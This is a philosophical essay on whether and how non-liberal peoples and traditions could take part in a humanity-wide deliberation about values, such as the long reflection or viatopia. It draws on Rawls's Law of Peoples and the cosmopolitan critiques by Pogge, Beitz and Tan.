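# Including non-liberal peoples in a humanity-wide deliberation about values

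## The idea of a humanity-wide deliberation and the three questions it raises

In a humanity-wide deliberation, people around the world would reflect at length on what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The best-known version is "the long reflection", proposed by Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who co-founded effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The choices they mainly have in mind are how humanity settles space and which values it builds into very powerful AI systems.

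Most of humanity lives under governments that are not liberal, and people under every kind of government follow religious or moral traditions that reject parts of liberalism. A liberal society, in the narrow sense used here, gives all its citizens a vote and equal basic liberties, such as freedom of worship and speech, as Norway does. A non-liberal society or tradition rejects or limits that equality. In Saudi Arabia, for example, nobody elects the national government. People from such societies and traditions may think that a deliberation run on liberal terms has its result fixed in advance, but one run on other terms could open basic liberties to negotiation.

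### The long reflection

MacAskill described the idea in two podcast interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages. He argued that Aristotle defended slavery despite being clever and morally serious, so people today are probably making moral mistakes just as large without noticing. A civilisation in that position should therefore keep its options open and work on finding better values. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He said that if the future lasts billions of years, this is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

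In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then reflect, and only then pursue its potential. MacAskill's sequence is much the same. During the reflection, nobody would settle other star systems or build civilisation around one plan. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would judge right and wrong, at least for a long time. MacAskill hoped that people with different value systems would find a goal they could all support. If they couldn't, he pictured a compromise, with part of the universe devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

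The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* gives estimates of how long the deliberation would take, ranging from centuries to millions of years. More recently some have suggested months, because AI might do much of the thinking. Stefan Torges, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, replied that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming", by which he means a change in what a person values. Hearing what a wiser self would value does not make anyone value it. Torges was writing about individuals and their future selves, but the point seems to apply to peoples too. A society that only receives the conclusions of other people's reflection has not gone through the change that made those conclusions convincing.

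### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader idea, viatopia, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one form it could take. A note to the essay defines a viatopia more strictly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

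MacAskill proposes that a society aim for viatopia, which means securing the things it would want whatever its destination: wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. A monarchy or a theocracy could accept all of these goals. He contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim at it, but later generations have usually found their ideals abhorrent. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

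The essay's second list is harder to treat as neutral. It includes cultivating people's motivation to reflect on their values and arranging collective deliberation so that "better arguments and ideas win out over time". A tradition that regards its central truths as revealed, or leaves their interpretation to qualified scholars, might see these aims as a rival doctrine. MacAskill does not discuss this objection. He has elsewhere described viatopia as a place "where many different moral points of view can flourish", in a passage that *Why viatopia is important* quotes, but a tradition could flourish there even if its members had no part in designing it.

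### Why irreversible choices matter

Settling space is the original example. The worry is that a civilisation that spreads before examining its values will spread its errors too, and that whoever goes first may be able to keep others out. Jordan Stone, also in Forethought's newsletter, estimated that a first mover could build a system of orbiting interceptors to destroy rivals' rockets as they launch for roughly $150–390 billion. Stone put the chance that such a lock-out would give one actor complete domination at about 5%, and the chance of a large but recoverable lead at about 85%.

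Fixing the values of AI systems raises a similar problem. Someone could build an AI that pursues a single moral theory and hand the future over to it. MacAskill rejects this option in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Lock-in can also happen gradually, without anyone having planned permanent rule. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he imagines a world government that can entrench itself for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty.

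In an article that MichaelA excerpts, Lukas Gloor doubts that the prospect of reflection offers much protection against bad futures. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the bad futures have already been avoided, and that the danger lies in the cases where such people never get control. Gloor was disputing a claim about priorities in reducing risk, but his argument also applies to participation, since whoever holds power when the reflection begins will largely decide who takes part.

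### What the proposals leave open about participation

The proposals give little detail on that subject, and they differ on what the participants are. In MacAskill's 2018 version, individuals debate. He also raised the idea of dividing the universe into ten billion equal parts, perhaps a thousand galaxies per person, and letting people trade, though he doubted this was the best process. Peoples, churches and states would get nothing in their own right under that scheme.

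By 2026 MacAskill was treating the matter as a set of open questions. In an interview summarised by Wiblin (2026) in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he asks how widely power should spread, whether AI systems and future generations should share in it, when the big decisions should be made, and whether to settle them by votes or by markets. He favours spreading power because he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would keep them even after reflecting. He likes the comparison with the convention that drafted the United States constitution in 1787, which he recalls as about forty people in a room for three months. The comparison is also apt in a way he does not mention, because the convention included no women, enslaved people or Native nations, though the constitution shaped all their lives.

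In MacAskill's more concrete schemes, the participants are states. In the *Bootstrapping* piece, the country that leads in AI invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after human-level AI. They may choose a temporary constitution and meet again. In a rougher note from Forethought, which its author does not plan to develop, the United States pauses its most advanced AI development for a month. Other countries that verifiably do the same may send delegates "to provide input", but the United States would probably make the decisions. This arrangement is meant to be politically feasible. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a coalition of democracies builds AGI, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. MacAskill tentatively prefers this to a project under the United Nations.

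These schemes are about governing a technological transition. A long reflection might follow other rules, but nobody seems to have written them. Aldred (2024) looked for work on whether to divide the future among people with different preferences or somehow combine those preferences, and reports in *Long Reflection Reading List* that he found no real discussion.

### Governments, traditions and persons

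V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, produces the most widely used count of regimes, drawing on ratings by several thousand scholars and country experts. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) estimate that 74% of the world's population lived under autocracy at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. The two middle rows below are calculated from their totals by subtraction.

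| Regime type | Share of humanity | People |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy (no real multi-party elections for national government) | 28% | 2.3 billion |
| Electoral autocracy (multi-party elections, but not free and fair) | 46% | 3.7 billion |
| Electoral democracy | 19% | 1.6 billion |
| Liberal democracy | 7% | 0.6 billion |

The total depends heavily on India, whose classification is disputed. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy, and Our World in Data lists its 1.4 billion people among those who have lost democratic rights. Counting India as a democracy would cut the autocratic share to about 57%, still a majority. V-Dem's "liberal democracy" is also more demanding than "liberal" as defined above, because it requires courts and legislatures that effectively check the executive. The United States no longer meets that standard, for the first time in more than fifty years, so it would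 be an awkward host for a convention meant to protect liberal values.

The table counts people by the kind of government they live under, which doesn't show what traditions they belong to or what they believe. A non-liberal government is a set of rulers and institutions, while a non-liberal tradition is a body of belief and practice, often with internal disagreements, that may cross many borders or predate every government its followers live under. A person who lives under such a government or belongs to such a tradition may not share its views. There are liberals in Riyadh, and there are people in Copenhagen who think that women should not hold religious or political authority. The Chinese government could take part in a global convention without a single Tibetan Buddhist or Chinese feminist being heard. A convention could also exclude every autocratic government and still hear from people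 who live under them, if it found a way to reach them.

### Terms from Rawls

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from John Rawls (1921–2002), the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism* (1993). Both books are mainly about a single democratic country.

A *comprehensive doctrine* is a religious, philosophical or moral view of what matters in life as a whole. Examples include Sunni Islam and utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much well-being they produce. *Reasonable pluralism* is lasting disagreement between such doctrines among people who are willing to cooperate on fair terms, such as a Catholic and an atheist who will never agree about God but who both follow fair laws and expect each other to. Rawls held that people disagree in this way because evidence is complicated, they weigh it differently, and they have different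 life experiences, not because they are stupid or selfish. He therefore thought that free discussion tends to preserve disagreement, and that only an oppressive state could hold a whole society to one doctrine.

That is a reason to doubt that a long reflection would end in agreement, although Rawls never wrote about one. A defender could answer that Rawls had in mind ordinary citizens with short lives and incomplete information, and that ten thousand years of study would remove some sources of disagreement. But it would do little to remove the differences that come from living different lives. MacAskill is unsure how far views would converge. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he considers possibilities ranging from large swathes of humanity converging to eight billion people holding eight billion views of the good, and he now puts more hope in trade and compromise than in convergence. Participation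 matters more under a compromise, because people who are absent have nobody to bargain for them.

*Public reason* is reasoning that does not depend on any one comprehensive doctrine, which people who share political power owe one another when they settle fundamental questions. For example, a legislator who opposes a law on assisted dying because life belongs to God gives a reason that atheists cannot be expected to accept. If she argues instead that sick people might come under pressure from their families, she gives a public reason. Rawls applied this limit to officials, candidates and citizens when they vote on basic matters, and left churches, universities and clubs free to argue as they liked. On his account, a global deliberation that only discussed values would probably not need the limit, but one that wrote binding rules might, because it would be more like a legislature.

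An *overlapping consensus* is agreement on principles that people each accept for reasons within their own doctrine. A Muslim may support freedom of worship because the Qur'an rules out compulsion in religion, while a follower of Kant may support it because people should govern themselves. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong enough to win. The difference would matter greatly after a deliberation about space or AI, since one party might soon become much stronger than the rest.

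Rawls's *original position* is a thought experiment in which representatives choose principles without knowing whom they represent. A representative who did not know whether she spoke for the religious majority or a small sect would choose equal freedom of conscience, because it would be rash to let the majority suppress the others. Rawls later applied the thought experiment to whole peoples instead of citizens, and included some non-liberal peoples that he called decent.

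### Admission, reasons and binding force

A humanity-wide deliberation raises three questions, and the views in the coming sections differ on each. *Who is admitted?* The candidates include individuals, governments, peoples and religious bodies, and someone has to decide whether a record of repression disqualifies any of them. *Which reasons count?* A participant may want to cite scripture, ancestral law or the authority of a party, and the others need to know whether such a reason can count toward the result or only help them understand the speaker. *Who is bound?* A conclusion about values might apply only to those who accept it, or to everyone.

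People can also be involved in different ways. They have *a hearing* if the others consider their reasons, and *a say* if they share in the decision. They are *bound* if they are subject to the result. In the American-led convention, China would get a hearing if it paused its own AI work, but probably no say, though treaties on space resources would still affect it. A country that refused to pause would not get a hearing. Future generations would be bound by nearly everything without any chance to speak. A church, by contrast, might gladly explain its teaching to the world but decline a vote, because voting would imply that a majority could settle the matter.

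A long reflection would also bind people before it produced a result. It works only if nobody settles space or locks in an AI's values while it is going on, so it needs a worldwide prohibition on both from the first day. A people that had never agreed to reflect would have to obey that prohibition too, possibly for thousands of years. Aldred's list has a separate heading for "opposers and defectors".

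## Rawls: toleration of decent non-liberal peoples

Anyone who invites non-liberal societies to a deliberation has to decide which of them to treat as equals. The best-known liberal answer is in *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999), which is about the foreign policy of a liberal society. Rawls concluded that liberal societies should accept certain non-liberal ones as full equals and should not press them to become liberal.

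Rawls deliberately starts from the liberal side. He says in the introduction that he takes up the viewpoint of non-liberal societies "not to prescribe principles of justice for them" but to check that liberal foreign policy is reasonable from that viewpoint. Liberals draft the terms and then ask whether others could accept them. In §17 he denies that this makes the terms merely Western. He thinks what counts is whether other societies could agree without accepting an inferior position.

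### Five types of society

Rawls uses *people* to mean a politically organised society with a moral character. Its government serves its members' basic interests, its members share enough sympathy to want to live under one government, and the society keeps fair agreements even when it could gain by breaking them. The Society of Peoples is made up of peoples that follow shared principles in dealing with one another, and it includes only two of Rawls's five types of society.

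| Type | Description | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A constitutional democracy with equal basic liberties | Equal member |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful, respectful of basic human rights and willing to consult its members | Equal member |
| Benevolent absolutism | Respects human rights and threatens nobody, but gives its members no real part in political decisions | Not a member, but may defend itself |
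| Burdened society | Lacks the political traditions, skills or resources to sustain a liberal or decent government | Not yet a member; members owe it help |
| Outlaw state | Wages aggressive war or violates human rights | Not a member; may face sanctions |

Rawls requires a decent people to let its members participate in politics, though it need not give each person a vote. A society ruled by a kind king who respected human rights and left his neighbours alone would not qualify as decent without such participation.

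In §2 Rawls contrasts peoples with states, which pursue power, wealth and glory and claim a right to treat their own populations as they please. A people wants secure borders, its own institutions and the respect of other peoples, and is ready to respect them in return. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, finds the contrast overdrawn. She argues that real countries behave worse than Rawls's peoples but better than his states, since real governments have already accepted limits on their sovereignty through treaties and international courts. An organiser applying the theory would be inviting governments that fall between the two.

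### Two rounds of agreement

Rawls first uses the original position inside a liberal society to find principles for its own institutions. In §§3–4 he uses it again, with representatives of liberal peoples. They know that their societies are liberal, but not how large, populous, strong or rich in resources those societies are. A representative who might be speaking for Luxembourg or the United States would not accept a rule that let strong peoples invade weak ones.

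These representatives do not choose among rival theories of justice, as the representatives of citizens do at home. They consider eight principles that Rawls takes from the history of international law, see no reason to depart from them, and debate how to interpret them. In short:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equals, and are parties to any agreement that binds them.
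4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* points out that all but the last of these principles are familiar from existing international law. Some need exceptions. For example, Rawls allows intervention against grave violations of human rights. He thinks the representatives would reject utilitarianism, because no people would accept hardship whenever another people stood to gain more. They would also reject a world government, which Rawls, like Kant, expects would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars.

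Rawls introduces decent peoples only after this, in §8, and their representatives meet separately. He argues that they would adopt the same eight principles as liberal peoples. They do not wage aggressive war, so they can accept the independence of others. They care about the good of their own members, so they want security, trade and help in emergencies. They keep their own principles for their domestic institutions. Rawls does not use the original position to design those institutions, because it would treat their members as free and equal citizens, which is a liberal idea.

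This second agreement proves less than it seems to, because Rawls defines decent peoples as peaceful and respectful of human rights and then finds that they accept principles requiring both. Förster reports the complaint that decent peoples are a mere construction, and allows that Rawls may have needed them to answer the charge of imposing liberal principles on everyone else. The argument does show that a society could accept the eight principles without being liberal, but it doesn't show how many real societies would accept them.

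Rawls considers the objection that a society that denies equality to its own members cannot fairly demand it from other societies. He replies that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. The comparison shows that equal treatment of differently organised bodies makes sense. Whether it is fair to the people inside them is harder to say, since leaving a country is usually much harder than leaving a church.

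### Why the parties represent peoples

In §11, Rawls refuses to place every person on Earth in a single original position, as several of his followers wanted. People in that position, not knowing their own country, would probably choose equal liberal rights for everybody. A liberal government that accepted this result would have to work towards making every society liberal, and it would have decided that all other kinds of society are unacceptable before examining any of them.

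Rawls had been less sure six years earlier. In *The Law of Peoples* (1993), an essay with the same title as the book, he wrote that there was "no clear initial answer" about where to begin and that philosophers should try the alternatives. He began with peoples partly because he had already worked out principles for a single society. He also noted that peoples organised under governments exist all over the world, and any workable principles must win their considered support. These are sensible reasons for choosing a starting point, but they don't show that peoples matter morally in their own right.

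In *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, Macedo (2004) tries to supply the missing moral reason. He argues that collective self-government deserves respect because people who tax one another, make law for one another and may draft one another into an army share responsibility for how they live. If such a community goes wrong, the mistake is "theirs to make". In his view, the world's diversity alone cannot settle what justice requires, and a ruler does not earn respect just by claiming to speak for his people's culture. His example is Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, who held that Asian societies give freedom of expression a lower priority than Western ones do.

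### What decency requires

Rawls sets out two criteria for a decent people in §8. The first is that it must be peaceful and pursue its aims through diplomacy and trade. Its religion may shape its government, and it may seek influence abroad, but only in ways that respect other societies' independence and their religious and civil liberties.

His other criterion concerns the legal system and has three parts:

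- The law secures basic human rights for all members of the people.
- It imposes real moral duties on everyone in the territory. People see these duties as fitting their shared idea of justice, and do not obey only because someone will punish them otherwise.
- Judges and officials sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law follows an idea of justice aimed at the common good, and they are willing to defend it in public.

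A decent society with an idea of justice aimed at the common good takes account of everyone's fundamental interests, as the society understands them, but need not treat people as equal citizens. Its members belong first to groups, such as religious communities or occupations, and have rights that let them do their part in those groups.

In §8 Rawls leaves the reader to judge these criteria rather than deriving them from anything more basic, and he guesses that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept a people that met them. He has liberal judges in mind, but in a real deliberation each side would judge the other. Förster notes that Rawls hardly considers why decent peoples should tolerate liberal ones, which many of their members may see as societies of unbelievers. She reconstructs an answer from the rest of the book: both sides want peace, gain from cooperation, and can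 endorse the eight principles.

### Kazanistan

Rawls invents a country called Kazanistan in §9 to show that a decent people is at least conceivable. It is a Muslim country without separation of church and state, and only Muslims can hold its highest offices. Members of other religions worship without fear, keep most civic rights and can rise to high command in the armed forces. Its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle. Its rulers have never sought an empire, unlike most Muslim rulers in Rawls's account, and they believe that minorities stay loyal if the majority treats them fairly. He mentions the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent.

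Kazanistan has no elections in which each citizen casts an equal vote for the government. It has a *decent consultation hierarchy*, a system of bodies through which groups put their views to the rulers. Rawls gives six guidelines for it:

1. The rulers consult all groups.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. The body representing each group includes some of the group's own members, who know and share its basic interests.
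4. The rulers make the final decision but must weigh what each body has said, and officials must explain the decision if called upon.
5. The decision follows the country's special priorities, such as being a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation whose fair terms are explicit.

Unlike a ruler who merely listens, officials in this system have a duty to answer dissent. Suppose that the government plans to close all shops on Fridays, and Christian shopkeepers, who already close on Sundays, object through their representatives. Officials must address the objection on its merits and may not dismiss the Christians as incompetent to understand the matter. If they answer that a Friday rest suits a Muslim people, the Christians may say that respect for minorities is also among the country's priorities, and the officials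 then owe them a fuller reply. Such protest can change policy, and Rawls imagines that it has already led to reforms in the position of women. But it must stay within the society's basic idea of justice. The shopkeepers also do not have an equal say, because the final decision remains with rulers who are all Muslims.

Rawls takes a defence of the arrangement from Hegel. On this view, individuals who vote one by one tend to think about their private economic interests, whereas people who speak for a group consider the wider life of the community. Rawls does not endorse the argument, but presents it as one that a decent people might reasonably hold. He also knew how easily consultation becomes a formality, and remarks in a footnote that in Islamic political history its purpose was often to secure loyalty to the caliph or to let him gauge the strength of the opposition.

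Rawls did not claim that Kazanistan was perfectly just, or that any such country existed. Förster looked for real examples and identified three: Oman, Qatar and Singapore. She considered three cases a weak empirical basis for generalising about how decent peoples behave. Together the three countries have fewer than 20 million inhabitants, while most of the world's people live under autocracies. Singapore also shows how hard it is to judge whether a people is decent, since Macedo cites its founding leader as someone who used culture to excuse restrictions.

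### The argument from mutual respect

To tolerate a society in Rawls's sense (§7), liberal peoples must leave it alone and also recognise it as an equal participating member of the Society of Peoples, with the rights and duties of membership. One of its duties is to explain its actions to other peoples in terms they can share.

A liberal society respects a citizen's religion as long as she practises it in ways compatible with justice. Rawls thinks that, by the same reasoning, it should respect a society built around a religion, provided that the society is decent. If liberals insisted that every society be liberal, they would break their own principle of toleration. The step from citizens to societies is probably the most disputed in the book. A liberal state tolerates the Catholic Church but does not let it govern, and critics whom Förster discusses conclude that toleration covers religious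 and moral views but not rival political systems.

Rawls then imagines an opponent who argues that non-liberal societies always deserve some kind of sanction because they fail to treat their members as free and equal. He accepts that they fail to do this, at least by liberal standards. But he says that concluding they always deserve sanction assumes what the opponent needs to prove, because nobody has yet worked out what terms peoples would agree on.

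Rawls's positive case for toleration is that disrespect does harm. If liberal peoples treat decent ones as inferiors, they wound the self-respect of whole peoples and of their individual members, and this may cause lasting bitterness. Anyone who denies respect therefore needs a strong reason, and the usual reasons don't apply to decent peoples, who protect human rights, consult their members and answer dissent. He adds that it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, which is a reason to leave them room to govern themselves.

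Respect may also encourage reform more than pressure does. All societies change, and dissent can gradually alter a decent people's idea of justice. Rawls believed that liberal democracy was superior to other forms of society, and he argued that liberals who share this belief should trust that a decent people, if respected, will see the advantages and become more liberal in its own way.

Rawls admits that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by liberal principles, and he calls what liberals would be permitting "injustice". He thinks that mutual respect, and a political climate that encourages reform, outweigh it. The prediction of reform is the weakest part of this argument, because Rawls says only that respect "may" lead to reform and offers no cases in which it did. The rest of his argument would stand even if respected peoples never changed, because it appeals to how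 decent peoples behave now. People such as Kazanistan's Christians bear this injustice, since they remain shut out of high office while their government enjoys good relations abroad.

For similar reasons, Rawls argues in §11 that neither an ideal United Nations nor liberal governments should pay decent peoples to liberalise, though private citizens may raise money for the purpose. Whether liberal governments may criticise decent peoples is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Macedo both read Rawls as ruling out official criticism. But in §11 he also writes that critical objections will continue and that raising them is "the right of liberal peoples", which could mean their governments or only their citizens. A deliberation on Rawls's model would need the more permissive reading, because people meeting to examine one another's values can't avoid the subject as diplomats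 often can.

### What Rawls would probably say about a global deliberation

Rawls never considered the three questions of admission, reasons and binding force for a humanity-wide deliberation, so the answers that follow are inferences from the book.

Rawls would probably admit liberal and decent peoples as equals. Individuals would take part through their people's representatives, and a church or tradition that crosses borders would have no seat of its own. Other societies would start outside, although Rawls says in §13 that well-ordered peoples should aim to bring every society in eventually. If Förster's short list of decent societies is even roughly right, this rule would at first exclude most of humanity. A Rawlsian could soften it by letting excluded societies present their views without taking part in decisions. Nothing in the eight principles forbids that, though in the forum Rawls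 describes in §13, well-ordered peoples agree on policy towards the others.

Only reasons that different peoples can share would count. Kazanistan's rulers could cite the Qur'an when setting priorities at home, but would need other grounds to justify a policy to Norway. This restriction fits badly with a deliberation about what is ultimately valuable, where Kazanistan's delegates might want to discuss the Qur'an itself. Rawls might well have kept such questions off the agenda. He writes in §18 that political liberalism leaves spiritual questions to each citizen because they are so important.

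Rawls's third principle makes peoples parties to the agreements that bind them, so a conclusion about values would bind a people only if it had agreed. The main exception would be human rights, which Rawls holds in §10 to bind every society. The worldwide ban on settling space during a long reflection would need a treaty. The others could appeal to self-defence against a people that refused to sign if its rockets seriously threatened their security, but they could not appeal simply to the value of reflecting first.

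### Decisions that peoples cannot make separately

The main gap in Rawls's theory, for this purpose, is that its eight principles are rules for separate societies living side by side. In §11 Rawls insists on distinguishing how peoples treat one another from how they treat their own members, and his toleration depends on that distinction. Kazanistan is allowed to favour Islam because its state religion has no political authority over other societies. But the values chosen for an AI system that would shape everyone's future would affect every society, so Kazanistan and Norway could not each go their own way. A rule against intervention does not help when every outcome, including doing nothing, affects both. MacAskill's idea of dividing up the universe would bring borders back and make Rawls's principles easier to apply, but peoples would still have to agree on the division.

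In §4, Rawls imagines joint institutions, including a trade organisation, a cooperative bank and a confederation similar to the United Nations. He remarks in §8 that liberal and decent peoples could share a single original position when they join in a federation. That would be a natural place to begin extending his theory, but he had in mind bodies like the European Community, which manage practical interests their members already share.

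The philosopher Allen Buchanan also raised a version of this problem, charging that Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of self-contained sovereign states. Macedo replies that the world has not vanished: people still govern themselves mainly through their own countries, and no international body has a comparable range of responsibilities. His reply works reasonably well for trade and taxation, but it is much weaker for a body that could decide how other star systems are used, because no country has ever had that power.

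In the 1993 essay, Rawls warned that political justice "does not cover everything". He thought that liberal ideas of justice might extend to other societies, future generations and some questions of health care, but doubted that they could settle what people owe to animals and the rest of nature. Participants in a long reflection would have to face that question too. Rawls set out no rule for what equal peoples should do when they disagree about it. Requiring every people's consent would let Tonga block a settlement that the rest of humanity wanted, while requiring only a majority of peoples would let the small ones outvote China and India together.

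## Pogge, Beitz and the cosmopolitan case against that toleration

Thomas Pogge and Charles Beitz were among the first philosophers to extend *A Theory of Justice* to the whole world. Both imagined an original position representing every person on Earth, and both criticised Rawls when he chose to represent peoples instead. As cosmopolitans, they hold that individual persons, not peoples or states, are the ultimate units of moral concern worldwide. In *Critical Notice*, Tan (2001) sides with them in a related dispute over whether justice limits economic inequality between countries.

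Cosmopolitans disagree about how much to tolerate. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, a reply to Rawls's 1993 essay, Pogge (1994) accepts that a just world could contain some non-liberal societies but objects to making the world's common rules less liberal to suit them. In *International Toleration*, Tan (2005) would deny good standing to any society that does not give its members the standard liberal rights.

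### Persons or peoples

Pogge's first argument turns Rawls's reasons for caring about justice within a country against his treatment of relations between countries:

1. Just institutions matter because of what they do for the individuals who live under them.
2. Agreements between countries affect those individuals too, partly through their institutions and partly in other ways, such as whether they have enough to eat.
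3. Whoever negotiates such an agreement should serve the interests that make it matter.

Therefore the parties to a global agreement should represent persons, not peoples.

Pogge imagines that the representatives choosing principles for a single society know a delegate will later negotiate for it abroad. He thinks they would tell her to protect its just institutions, but also to look after its members' wider interests, since the institutions exist for the members' sake. In Rawls's 1993 essay, by contrast, the delegates care only whether their peoples can have the domestic institutions they consider just.

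Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, calls the principle behind this argument *normative individualism*: only the interests of individual human beings count in settling moral questions. Rawls follows this principle in his domestic theory, where an association's interests count only so far as individuals identify with it, but his international theory gives peoples interests of their own. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, likewise thinks Rawls differs from cosmopolitans mainly in treating societies as moral agents, with their own interests and a capacity to bear responsibility over time.

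Rawls avoided individualism partly because he thought decent peoples could reasonably reject it. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, asks why they should reject it. In the 2004 article he points out that decent peoples, as Rawls describes them, also care about the good of their members. The delegates could therefore at least count the individual interests that both liberal and decent societies recognise. A society that believes God will judge each soul separately already takes individuals seriously, even if it reserves its high offices for some of them.

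Pogge also finds the idea of a people too vague for the role Rawls gives it. He asks whether the Kurds, the Maori and the Sami count as peoples, and whether a person can belong to more than one. Rawls doesn't answer these questions, but anyone allocating seats at a deliberation would have to.

In *Rawls*, Freeman (2007) defends the decision to start from societies. A society enforces its rules on everyone in it, so each member is owed a justification. It also makes people who they are, since without social cooperation they would have no language, property or morality. Trade and cultural exchange with other societies bring great benefits, but they are normally voluntary, and a society can survive without them.

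This explains why justice within a society might need principles of its own, but it does not show that a people has interests apart from those of its members. When the subject is AI or space, Freeman's reasoning even seems to support the cosmopolitans. If someone enforced a worldwide decision about which values a very powerful AI system should follow, nobody could opt out and the effects would reach into every part of life. Freeman thinks a society's rules must be justifiable to each of its members because those rules have the same two features.

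Macedo defends self-governing peoples only if dissenters, minorities and the worst-off have a voice and rulers respond to it. Under this demanding condition, respect for a people depends on what it does for its members, which is close to Pogge's own view. Pogge accepts that self-government matters, but adds that a people's decisions often burden those who had no part in making them, such as later generations or people at the bottom of a hierarchical society.

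The argument therefore works well as a claim about whose interests count, but it leaves open what those interests are. Tan says that everyone has an interest in being free to form, pursue and revise an idea of the good life, and concludes that representatives of persons would choose liberal rights for all. A devout woman who thinks that losing her faith would ruin her might deny that she has any interest in being free to revise it. Tan could answer that a representative who might be speaking for a doubter would want that freedom anyway. But how much that freedom weighs against the devout woman's wish to live in a society that upholds her faith depends on which interests the philosopher began with.

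### Toleration at home and abroad

Rawls compares tolerating decent peoples with tolerating religious citizens. The cosmopolitans think the comparison, properly made, supports a different conclusion:

1. A liberal state tolerates non-liberal religions and ways of life, but does not let their followers replace its liberal constitution.
2. The world, like a state, can have only one set of common institutions.
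3. Liberals have no better reason to give way over the world's institutions than over those of their own state.

Therefore liberals should leave room for some non-liberal societies but keep the world's common institutions liberal.

Pogge imagines two American neighbours. If one wants to be a Catholic and the other an atheist, both can have their way. But if one wants to organise the United States like the Catholic Church and the other wants a liberal state, one must lose. Similarly, Algeria could be a religious state while the United States remained a liberal democracy, but the world could not be organised by both the Koran and liberal principles. Rawls would never say that liberal institutions at home wrong citizens who reject liberalism, so Pogge asks why non-liberals abroad should get an accommodation that those at home do not.

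Pogge also calls the arrangement one-sided because, unlike in a bargain, only one side gives something up. Under Rawls's scheme, liberals moderate their demands out of respect for others, while the non-liberal peoples get the rules they would have wanted anyway.

Rawls accused his opponents of assuming what they needed to prove, and Tan makes the same charge against him. Tan argues that a theory of justice should establish what deserves toleration from liberals, so it can't begin by assuming that decent peoples deserve it. He credits Beitz with a similar objection, that Rawls relies on a "pre-theoretical" understanding of toleration.

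Maffettone (2015) offers one reply in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Porter. On Porter's account, Rawls applies the same principle at home and abroad: liberals owe a justification to non-liberals who are willing to comply with just terms for the right reasons. This covers religious citizens who support a liberal constitution and decent peoples who support the eight principles. Maffettone acknowledges that this doesn't settle what the terms should be. Rawls's terms require religious citizens to accept equal rights for their neighbours but don't require this of Kazanistan's rulers.

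Maffettone has a better answer to the complaint about one-sidedness. Liberal peoples already protect liberal rights at home, and if they wrote those rights into international law, outsiders would gain some control over how to apply them. A liberal country facing repeated terrorist attacks might want to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists, and its citizens would have reason to want to make that decision themselves. Even a world of only liberal peoples might therefore choose modest international rules. Maffettone claims only that Rawls's critics need to weigh self-government against individual rights, not that it always outweighs them.

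The argument from home and abroad is fairly weak against the eight principles, because they mostly leave societies to run themselves and Kazanistan doesn't seek to run the world. The argument is much stronger where everyone must live with one outcome, as with the values of a world-shaping AI system. Even there, it gives liberals a reason to stand by their principles but gives no one else a reason to accept them. A believer who wants the world to follow the Koran could use the same argument to refuse any compromise with liberals.

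### Dissenters and those who speak for them

Another objection concerns the people a government claims to represent:

1. Every society has members who reject its official view.
2. In a decent hierarchical people, the hierarchy settles how dissenters may speak and who may speak for them, and this may be the very thing they object to.
3. Rawls asks other peoples to respect such a society as an equal and not to take sides in its internal disputes.

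Therefore an agreement among peoples could bind dissenters whose objections never reached the other parties.

Tan imagines a subordinate group whose members may question their position only through leaders whose authority is part of the problem. He adds that a society without visible dissent may have suppressed it by indoctrination. Pogge thinks that the people who suffer most from global inequality rarely give considered support to their rulers' hierarchical values. He offers no evidence for this, and many poor people are sincerely attached to hierarchical religions. But rulers who forbid open disagreement can't show how much support they have either.

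Rawls requires officials to answer dissent, and he suggests that where a group has long suffered oppression, most of its representatives might come from those whose rights have been violated. These measures could do a lot of good at home, but they give a dissenter no way to address other peoples.

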